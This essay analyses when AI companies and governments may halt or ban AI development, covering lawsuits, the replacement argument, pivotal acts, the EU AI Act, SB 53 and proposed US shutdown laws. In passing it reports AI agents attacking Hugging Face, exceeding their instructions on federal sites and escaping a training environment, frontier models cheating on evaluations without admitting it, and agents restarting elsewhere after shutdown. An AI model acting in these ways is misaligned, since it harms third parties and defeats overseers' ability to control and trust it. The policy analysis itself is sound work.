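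The seriousness of damage to an election is harder to explain on any view that compares individuals' claims, because each citizen seems to have lost so little. Full aggregation can count the effects of a bad law on everyone who lives under it. Someone who rejects full aggregation could reply that every citizen has a serious claim to a fair election, and that a company that secretly changes the result violates millions of these claims at once. Either way, regular audits would be more proportionate than a halt, unless companies found ways to evade them.

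People asking courts to stop AI development rely mainly on dangers other than harm to users. The eight states want OpenAI to change ChatGPT and pay penalties, but some of their demands would also restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that these were aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). California's separate suit, the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that OpenAI should have foreseen a cyberattack in July 2026, when hundreds of its experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, a group of nonprofits sued five companies to stop them from developing advanced systems. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), they sued because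 of the spread of biological weapons and cyberattacks, which also threaten people who have never used a chatbot.

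## When developers should stop their own work or try to stop others

A company that decides not to finish or sell an AI model needs very little justification. It hasn't promised the model to anyone, and the people who would have bought it lose something they had no right to. In the same way, a novelist who burns her manuscript doesn't violate anyone's rights, even though she may deprive the world of a masterpiece.

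Type restrictions therefore hardly limit a developer's decision to stop its own work. They limit the reasons that can justify harming people, and a company that withholds a new product usually harms nobody in that sense. It could abandon a music generator because its managers find machine-made songs dreary, or even because its engineers are bored, but such reasons would not justify a government raid on a rival's office.

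Developers sometimes have obligations that count against stopping their own work. They owe customers the service they have paid for, and users who depend on a system can complain if it is suddenly withdrawn. A company may also have a duty to rescue people when it can easily do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a company had such a cure ready and could easily provide it, withholding it would be wrong. Patients have a much weaker claim to an unfinished model that might someday help a scientist find a cure.

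### When permission becomes a duty

A developer may stop for almost any reason, but it has a duty to stop if continuing would expose other people to a danger that the benefits don't justify. The distinction between doing and allowing harm makes a release harder for a developer to justify, because a company that releases a lethal system does harm, while one that withholds a useful system only fails to help. The same distinction can make a ban harder for a government to justify.

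Suppose harm done counts three times as much as help withheld. The developer of the system whose medicine would save 15,000 patients must then stop if the system would kill more than 5,000 people. A government that weighed every death equally would have no case for intervening until the number passed 15,000. If the system would kill 10,000, the company ought to stop, but the government ought not to force it to. This will seem strange to anyone who thinks only outcomes matter, but most other people already accept that a doctor may not kill two patients to save three.

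The developer also judges its own case, because its managers are estimating the danger of a product that may make them rich. None of the people at risk has agreed to that danger. If the managers find that the benefits exceed the harms by a tenth, a small error in their own favour could account for the whole difference. They should require a much wider margin before going ahead, or let outsiders check the estimate.

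Häggström concluded in 2025 that the leading companies were already violating this duty, because they could not give meaningful guarantees that their systems would not one day kill everyone. He suggested several reasons why they carried on, including commercial pressure and confidence that they could handle the danger. Another was that each company thought it important to build superintelligence before the others did. DeepMind's founders wanted to create it for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. The remaining reason was the belief that if one company didn't build the technology, someone else would. Häggström thinks this helps explain the companies' behaviour but doesn't excuse it.

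### The replacement argument

The belief that someone else will build it anyway can be set out as an argument against any duty to stop:

1. If this company stops, a rival will build a similar system at about the same time.
2. The rival will be no more careful, and perhaps less.
3. So stopping will not make anyone safer.
4. A company has a duty to stop only if stopping would make people safer.
5. So this company has no duty to stop.

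The first premise is plausible when several companies are at similar stages of development. But if a rival finishes three months later, researchers have three more months in which they could make the rival's system safer. The premise can also be self-fulfilling. If each company is hurrying because the others are, one company slowing down may give the others less reason to hurry.

Whether the third premise is true depends on how rivals react. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe over the next five years, each of its four rivals has a 3% chance, and these chances are independent.

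| What happens | Each rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| The careful company carries on | 3% | 12.4% |
| It stops and its rivals do not react | 3% | 11.5% |
| It stops and its rivals take more risks | 3.3% | 12.6% |
| It stops and its rivals become more careful | 2.8% | 10.7% |

If the rivals do not react, the company's exit reduces the total risk by only 0.9 percentage points. But if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that would mean about 70 million fewer expected deaths, so even a small reduction in the total risk can be an excellent reason to stop.

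The exit would backfire if it raised each rival's risk above about 3.24%. This could happen if customers switched to the rivals, or if nobody else pressed for strict safety standards. But a company that gave up a fortune because its product was too dangerous might alarm legislators and embarrass its competitors. Supporters call this course "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, sides with them against the blogger Scott Alexander, author of *Against SURA*. Nobody can measure the rivals' reactions well enough to know which row of the table is right.

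### Why a company's own contribution matters

Suppose five gunmen shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway. If people had a duty to refrain from harm only when refraining would make a difference, none of the five would have had a duty not to shoot. That is absurd, so the fourth premise is false as a general rule. Likewise, five AI companies could not each excuse causing harm by saying that the other four would have caused it anyway.

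The philosopher Bernard Williams described a closer case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and probably do more damage. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. Häggström takes a firmer position on AI, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do.

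A company has a better defence if it can show that its presence makes the whole industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes this claim for Anthropic, while denying that the company is trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He argues that a successful, careful company leads its rivals to raise their standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies usually become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it.

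If this is right, continuing could be the lesser evil, like taking a job as a prison guard in order to treat the prisoners less cruelly. But the harm it prevents has to be substantially greater than the harm it does. In the example above, if the company's own contribution to the risk is given triple weight, its presence is justified only if each rival's risk would rise from 3% to about 3.7% without it. A few stories about recruitment are weak evidence for an effect that large, especially when they come from the person who runs the company.

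Amodei also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. This is a serious problem for the lesser-evil defence, which requires that no less harmful option would work. If a company could keep most of its good influence while letting others lead, it would be hard to justify pushing the frontier forward.

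Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a very demanding condition. A surgeon may believe an operation can succeed and still think it far too dangerous to attempt. Similarly, Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe is consistent with believing that safe AI is possible.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that AI may need to slow down but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two companies may both race, even if each would like more time for safety work, because whichever one waited would lose customers.

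The comparison applies better to revenue than to extinction. A company that falls behind loses money even if its rival's model is safe. But its owners gain nothing from winning if their own model kills them. The more seriously they take that possibility, the more reason they have to stop even if nobody else does.

A common response to the dilemma is for each company to promise to stop if the others do. This is reasonable when stopping alone would achieve little, but it also gives companies an excuse to do nothing. The promise is worth much more if the company says exactly what its rivals would have to do and lets outsiders check that it keeps its promise. In the meantime, the company has a duty to take the precautions that work even if no other company takes them.

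### What Anthropic and OpenAI did alone

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview without waiting for rivals to do the same, because the model had shown hacking ability that Anthropic feared would be used in cyberattacks. The restriction gave defenders a head start but did not slow development, since Anthropic went on to train stronger models.

OpenAI has halted development twice. The first time was in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the second halt, in September, which came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. One group had posted already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had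 additional safeguards.

Neither halt depended on rivals stopping too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI attributes the September halt to an agent that escaped from a closed training environment, and says that stopping had "a real competitive cost". This is good evidence that a leading company can pause alone, at least for a while. However, OpenAI waited both times until something went wrong, and that policy works only if the first incidents are mild enough to learn from.

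Other delays in 2026 were less voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged the model's capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic. Such a delay doesn't show what a company would do without government pressure.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay, so this is a clearer case of pre-emptive action than OpenAI's halts. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the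 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also promised a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time.

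Häggström thinks the offer is tiny. He calculates that if the company loses control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days will have given humanity 84 extra days. His calculation leaves out what researchers might learn during the delay. But two weeks is not long to study a new model, and Amodei himself thinks the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström complains that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same.

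### What they would do only with others

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Many people at the leading companies agree that progress should slow, or may have to, but most of their proposals depend on somebody else acting.

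The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter's first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The letter referred only broadly to "emerging risks" and named no level of danger at which anyone should slow down. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories, by then 1,224 employees, wanted mechanisms to use later, not a slowdown now. Signing committed none of them to stop work, and the letter said competitive pressure keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone.

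Amodei was more specific in September, when he named four harms: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally willing to ignore its instructions, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

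His plan was to slow progress without halting it. Anthropic committed to the first step, giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's to check its safety practices. The next step requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the last requires governments to coordinate with authoritarian states. He still regards stopping altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

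On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to prevent humanity from losing control over its future, and they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that causes this loss. They give keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a series of capability limits, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

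One proposal is to measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the actual next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. The advantage is that companies can compare a single number. But two models with the same score could differ greatly in how dangerous they were, for example if only one had been trained further on hacking.

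As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until companies settle those questions, no one can say when the proposal would require OpenAI to stop. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. This is a good reason to want shared rules, but a poor reason to follow a rival past a limit that OpenAI itself considers unsafe to exceed.

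In 2026, both companies accepted unilateral pauses lasting weeks, but made much longer pauses depend on others. If their leaders' estimates of the danger are right, this is too little. Even a company that rejects SURA could publish the level of risk at which it would stop alone.

Companies may also try to stop one another by persuasion or agreement, which needs little justification if they are honest. Amodei warns that some agreements to slow down would be legally difficult without government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law, because cartels raise prices the same way.

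### Using AI to stop everyone else

The most drastic proposal is for a leading developer to use its own AI to stop all other dangerous projects. This is the best-known example of a "pivotal act", the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an action that would greatly improve humanity's long-term prospects. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a leading developer's restraint cannot protect the world for long, because other groups will have the same dangerous capability within a few years. If one of them is bound to build a system that kills everyone, and governments are too slow to prevent it, the first developer with a safe and sufficiently powerful system should use it to stop them.

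Fear of a less careful rival is used to justify both continuing to build (the replacement argument) and stopping the rival by force (the pivotal act). The case for force is strongest in an emergency. If a rival were about to launch a system that would almost certainly kill everyone, and no government could act in time, disabling the system might be justified as the lesser evil.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to planning for such an act in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that the danger would remain if one group built safe AI while unsafe projects continued. But he denies that the first group should therefore shut the others down. He thinks it matters who stops them, and that a private company has no authority to use force against everyone else, just as governments do not let even well-meaning citizens build private arsenals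 to deal with dangerous neighbours.

His other objection is that the plan would provoke the people it was meant to stop. A company that intended to disable its competitors would find it hard to cooperate with them in good faith, and they would have reason to distrust it. Competitors might rush to finish their own systems first, or a government might seize the company's systems. The company's staff would also be under pressure to act rashly before anyone could stop them. The plan could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, even though the company was founded to prevent one.

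Keeping the company's intention secret, as a defender might suggest, would make the legitimacy problem worse, because nobody outside could question the company's judgement before it acted. A leak would also confirm its rivals' worst fears.

The danger of a mistake grows with the number of companies willing to act. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they must stop all the others. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them attacks without good reason is about 65%. A company that attacks might also be wrong about its own AI, and would then have given an unsafe system control over everyone else's. It would also be using force against some developers who had taken every reasonable precaution and were not liable to attack, and cutting off patients and businesses that relied on their systems.

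Critch objects to AI developers planning to build and use an emergency means of shutting down an out-of-control AI system, but not to humanity having one. A developer with an AI system powerful and trustworthy enough to stop every other project could instead show governments the danger and help them detect violations of an agreement. The developer could claim that force was necessary only if it had already tried this or there was no time to try.

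## When governments may halt or ban AI by law

A legislature can order all AI companies to stop, whereas a private company has no authority to shut down its competitors. A law also removes one of the usual excuses for racing, because a company that obeys it does not fall behind rivals in the same country. But the law may take AI systems away from people who rely on them, so the government has to show that it is preventing enough harm of the right type.

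### Whether states have a duty to restrain AI

Most supporters of a ban argue that governments may restrain AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already requires it. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. AI might cause human extinction, although nobody knows how likely this is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, this uncertainty does not excuse a delay that could have irreversible consequences.
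3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
5. So states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Druzin and colleagues call the risk "non-zero", but that is too low a standard because even crossing a street carries a non-zero risk. Their argument is stronger when they cite the many experts who think the chance is not trivial. They also acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires.

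The fourth premise has good support in human rights law. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act on the warning. The duty to protect life can therefore apply before anyone is harmed, and when nobody knows who the victims will be.

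But the same court held in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) that this duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. Turkey could have met the duty without such a burden, because a system for extracting the gas would not have been very expensive. A ban on advanced AI, by contrast, might cost the government little but deprive the public of a great deal, and a fair test of proportionality has to include that loss.

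Some of those losses could be lives. In the example of the system that would kill 20,000 people but produce a medicine that would save 15,000, the patients have a right to life too. The United Nations committee that interprets this right says states should take reasonable steps to ensure access to health care. A government therefore can't treat the duty to protect life as counting only in favour of a ban.

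The argument still shows that governments may not ignore the danger. Requiring safety tests or preparing a way to halt AI in an emergency would burden people very little, so even a modest chance of disaster could make these measures obligatory. A duty to ban AI would require much better evidence that the ban would prevent more deaths than it caused and that milder laws would fail.

### What the European Union bans

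The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of uses. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that, since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people.

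A legislature can justify these bans without knowing how many people the apps harm. Making a fake nude image of even one woman without her consent seriously wrongs her, and banning the apps takes nothing important from anyone else.

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through deceptive or subliminal techniques, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Without that condition, the ban might cover a good deal of ordinary advertising. According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so a company could not defend an exploitative chatbot merely by showing that each conversation did little damage.

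The Act allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. Police may not use it to catch people who drop litter, even if the cameras could identify many of them.

The Act treats general-purpose models more leniently. It uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers that come from the most capable models and could spread widely, including serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which measures scale rather than harm. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, but may normally keep selling the model.

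The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary and appropriate. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The difference between the two parts of the Act makes sense because a ban on nudification removes one harmful use, whereas withdrawing a general-purpose model would also take it away from doctors, programmers and students.

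### Fifty deaths in a single incident

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

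The words "single incident" may exclude deaths linked to chatbots. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each after a separate conversation, the total would be above 50, but the natural reading is that these were 60 incidents with one death each. A lawyer might argue that they were a single incident if the same faulty update caused them all. Even then, encouraging suicide does not fit easily into the law's list of behaviours, so the definition would probably still exclude these deaths.

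Some small harms can still meet the condition. If a model stole $150 from each of ten million people in one cyberattack, the total loss of $1.5 billion would exceed the threshold, although nobody would have lost very much. The law therefore adds up small financial losses from the same incident but leaves out much worse losses when they come from separate incidents.

This is defensible if the purpose is to prepare for sudden disasters, since other laws can deal with scattered harm. Perez counts 13 recent statutes in 12 American states about companion chatbots. Each requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires companies to end the conversation. Under a California bill that failed in 2026, if a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop responding until a human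 moderator had reviewed what the user said. This halt would have been very limited, since the service would have kept running for every other user.

SB 53's threshold is surprisingly high given how little the law requires. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a model. Preventing 50 deaths could justify a much more intrusive measure. Some reporting duties have a lower threshold, since a developer must report a loss of control that kills or injures even one person.

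### When small harms to consumers add up

American consumer protection law takes nearly the opposite approach to small harms spread across many people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Under the commission's 1980 policy statement, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

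The pest-control company Orkin, for example, promised customers that their annual fees would stay the same, then raised the fees on about 207,000 contracts. It collected more than $7 million extra, or about $34 per contract. A federal appeals court agreed in 1988 that this was a substantial injury, even though few customers would have noticed losing $34.

Under the rule, the FTC also disregards trivial and speculative harms, and usually emotional distress. A chatbot that slightly shifted a billion people's political opinions would be a hard case because nobody would have lost money or health, though the FTC might still object that the company had deceived its users. A faulty display that gave a billion people headaches would probably qualify. The FTC would then have to weigh the headaches against the system's benefits, including the lives of the 100 hospital patients, and the law does not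 specify how.

An order under this law can require a company to delete a model as well as stop a practice. The FTC accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Perez describes the resulting 2024 order, which banned the company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years and required it to delete any models made from its customers' images. Such orders are easier to justify than a ban on AI research, because the company can still run its shops and its customers lose very little. But it is hard to check that a company has complied, since it can secretly keep a copy of a model.

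### Three proposals for stopping frontier AI

Several American proposals in 2026 would give the federal government more power over the most capable AI systems. The most restrictive is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

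Amodei's outline, published in November, would require risk assessments and outside testing, and place evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to observe the longer waiting period he favours before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government less power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

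| Proposal | What triggers a halt | What the government must prove | Must the harm be imminent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system has a listed capability | That the system has the capability, but not that it will do harm | No |
| Amodei's outline | A much stronger model, or risky training | Nothing about danger for the waiting period; that training is risky for a block | Not for the waiting period |
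| Anthropic's leaked bill | A catastrophic risk | The risk, to a court | Yes |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence broadly. According to their summary, the term covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of this definition would include a system that was as capable as people but perfectly safe.

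The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that one of these traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In their press release, the sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers, and hacking is another listed trait. By the sponsors' account, then, the bill would outlaw systems that people already use. Because it covers possession as well as development, a university could break the law by keeping a copy of such a model.

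Reason also objects, less convincingly, that the bill would ban AI for what it could do rather than for harm it has done. A law against drunk driving does not require proof that a particular driver would have crashed, and a legislature may be right to ban something before it causes an irreversible disaster. The problem with banning the precursor traits is how much else the ban would take away. A drunk driver can take a taxi home, but a hospital might have no good substitute for a general-purpose model that had one of the banned traits.

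An individual could also go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist, for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Someone who recklessly builds a system that could kill millions may well be liable to severe punishment, but the same maximum is much harder to justify for someone who misjudges whether a research assistant "greatly" accelerates AI research. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which would be easier to defend if it defined the term. According to Reason, the original bill uses the phrase only once and never defines it.

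Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness. Its imminence requirement protects companies from speculative claims, but it could also keep the government from acting in time. A model could become impossible to control before the government could prove to a court that disaster was imminent. Perez warns that catastrophic harms may unfold too quickly for courts or agencies to gather evidence.

Acting quickly on secret evidence is risky too. When the government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. Anthropic restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method. Perez quotes Anthropic's view that any power to impose such restrictions should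 be exercised through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Aviation law offers a better template. In 2019, after two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, without having to prove that a third crash was about to happen. It lifted the grounding once it was satisfied with the repairs. An AI law could similarly let an agency halt a model for a few weeks on modest evidence and require stronger evidence for each extension, which would limit the damage from a mistaken order.

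Amodei's waiting period avoids much of the problem of proof because it would apply automatically, but a safe model would have to wait as long as a dangerous one. A delay of two or three months is a minor drawback if researchers use it to study the model. However, the delay would not stop a system that escaped during training, so his outline also needs the power to block training.

### Whether a milder law would be enough

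One alternative to a ban is strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm from its AI even if it had been careful. Companies could still develop useful systems, and they would have a financial reason to make them safer.

Strict liability works best when the harm is easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing ten million people. If courts valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $100 trillion, a hundred times what the company could pay. The expected harm would be $100 billion, but the company's expected loss from damages would be only $1 billion, so it could profit from a release that was terrible for everyone else.

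The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in cases of smaller harm where a company has risked harm too large to compensate. A company would then have to worry about near misses as well as disasters. This would help if smaller accidents usually came before a disaster, but not if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to kill everyone.

Mandatory testing is meant to find the danger before release. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Josh Hawley, would have the Department of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Tests can show that a model is good at hacking or helps people make weapons, but they are less reliable for showing that a model is safe. Perez cites a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that every frontier model it examined had tried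 to cheat on its evaluations and none reliably admitted it.

Licensing would prevent a company from releasing a model until the model passed required tests, and could also apply to training. Unlike a ban, it would let companies continue with systems they could show to be safe enough. But if regulators demanded proof that no existing test could provide, nobody would get a licence. How much licensing differs from a ban therefore depends partly on how much evidence regulators require.

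Sanders and Casar's bill would eventually lead to licensing for advanced systems that were not superintelligent. Its supporters can argue that the pause is necessary because the government doesn't yet have an agency that could issue the licences. That is a good reason to delay the training of more powerful models, but a poor reason to remove existing models that have been useful and reasonably safe. If the pause lasts until the agency is ready, slow work by officials would also prolong it, and a future government could turn it into a ban by leaving the agency's posts unfilled.

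A ban might be necessary if the danger were so great that no test could make a release acceptable, but it would have to be broad enough to work. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss how hard it would be to keep a ban in place for thousands of years. Governments might allow existing systems and ban only more powerful ones, but the line between them would be unclear. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer but would destroy far more of value. The most radical ban the philosophers consider would cover programming languages, and it would do so much damage that it might be disproportionate even if it were necessary to prevent the harm.

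Limits on specialised computer chips would be a less drastic way to enforce a ban, because the chips are scarce and very hard to make. A government could restrict how companies use the most powerful chips while still allowing research on smaller systems. This would preserve much more of AI's benefit than a ban on software, so it is more likely to pass the necessity test, provided that companies could not build dangerous systems with the chips they were still allowed to use.

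### Cases in which nobody could order a stop

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often the law prevents anyone from stopping harmful AI. He used 80 incidents to develop his method, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the remaining 1,400 by what had stopped the system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. Where their classifications differed, Perez applied rules he had fixed in advance, and he decided some difficult cases himself.

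He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of those cases, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the legal authority to order or carry it out in 506 cases, and the technology was missing in 126.

One of his examples is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts kept using it for years after journalists and researchers reported that it was inaccurate and racially biased. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing it and withdrawing it if necessary.

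The proportions change sharply with the type of harm, as these figures for the 632 cases show.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Physical harms, especially deaths, give the strongest reason for a halt. New legal powers might prevent a lot of fraud and discrimination, but they would often not help with a car or robot that nobody could stop in time. Of the 51 physical cases in which the necessary technology was missing, 18 involved chatbots, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. The necessary technology was also missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that act with little supervision.

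The figure of 506 is less certain than it looks. Perez classified harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he thinks nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance. Classifying these cases as technical gaps would make the number much lower. The two AI models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents, and when Perez checked 24 difficult cases in which they had agreed, he changed five. The database contains mostly things that went wrong, so it tends to miss systems that somebody quietly stopped before they did harm.

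Even so, the study is good evidence that governments lack powers they might need. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. South Korea, for example, lets central government agencies require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, which limits the power by both the type of harm and how soon it is expected. Vietnam lets officials suspend a system after a serious incident. The European Union requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to use it.

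The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed American law, would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. This would restrict companies far less than a ban, because they could keep developing AI unless something went wrong. The law would still need to account for the damage a shutdown could do. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure.

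Stopping an AI agent can also require action in several places. If its developer cuts off the model, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. If a company shuts down the server running the agent, the agent may start again elsewhere. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. A legal power to order a shutdown would therefore achieve little unless companies had already built and tested the means to carry it out.

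### Using accidents to win support for a ban

Even a justified ban needs political support, and people may not support one until AI has done obvious harm. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure prevents an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody stops further development, and ten years later a more powerful system gets around the safety measure and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned the research in time.

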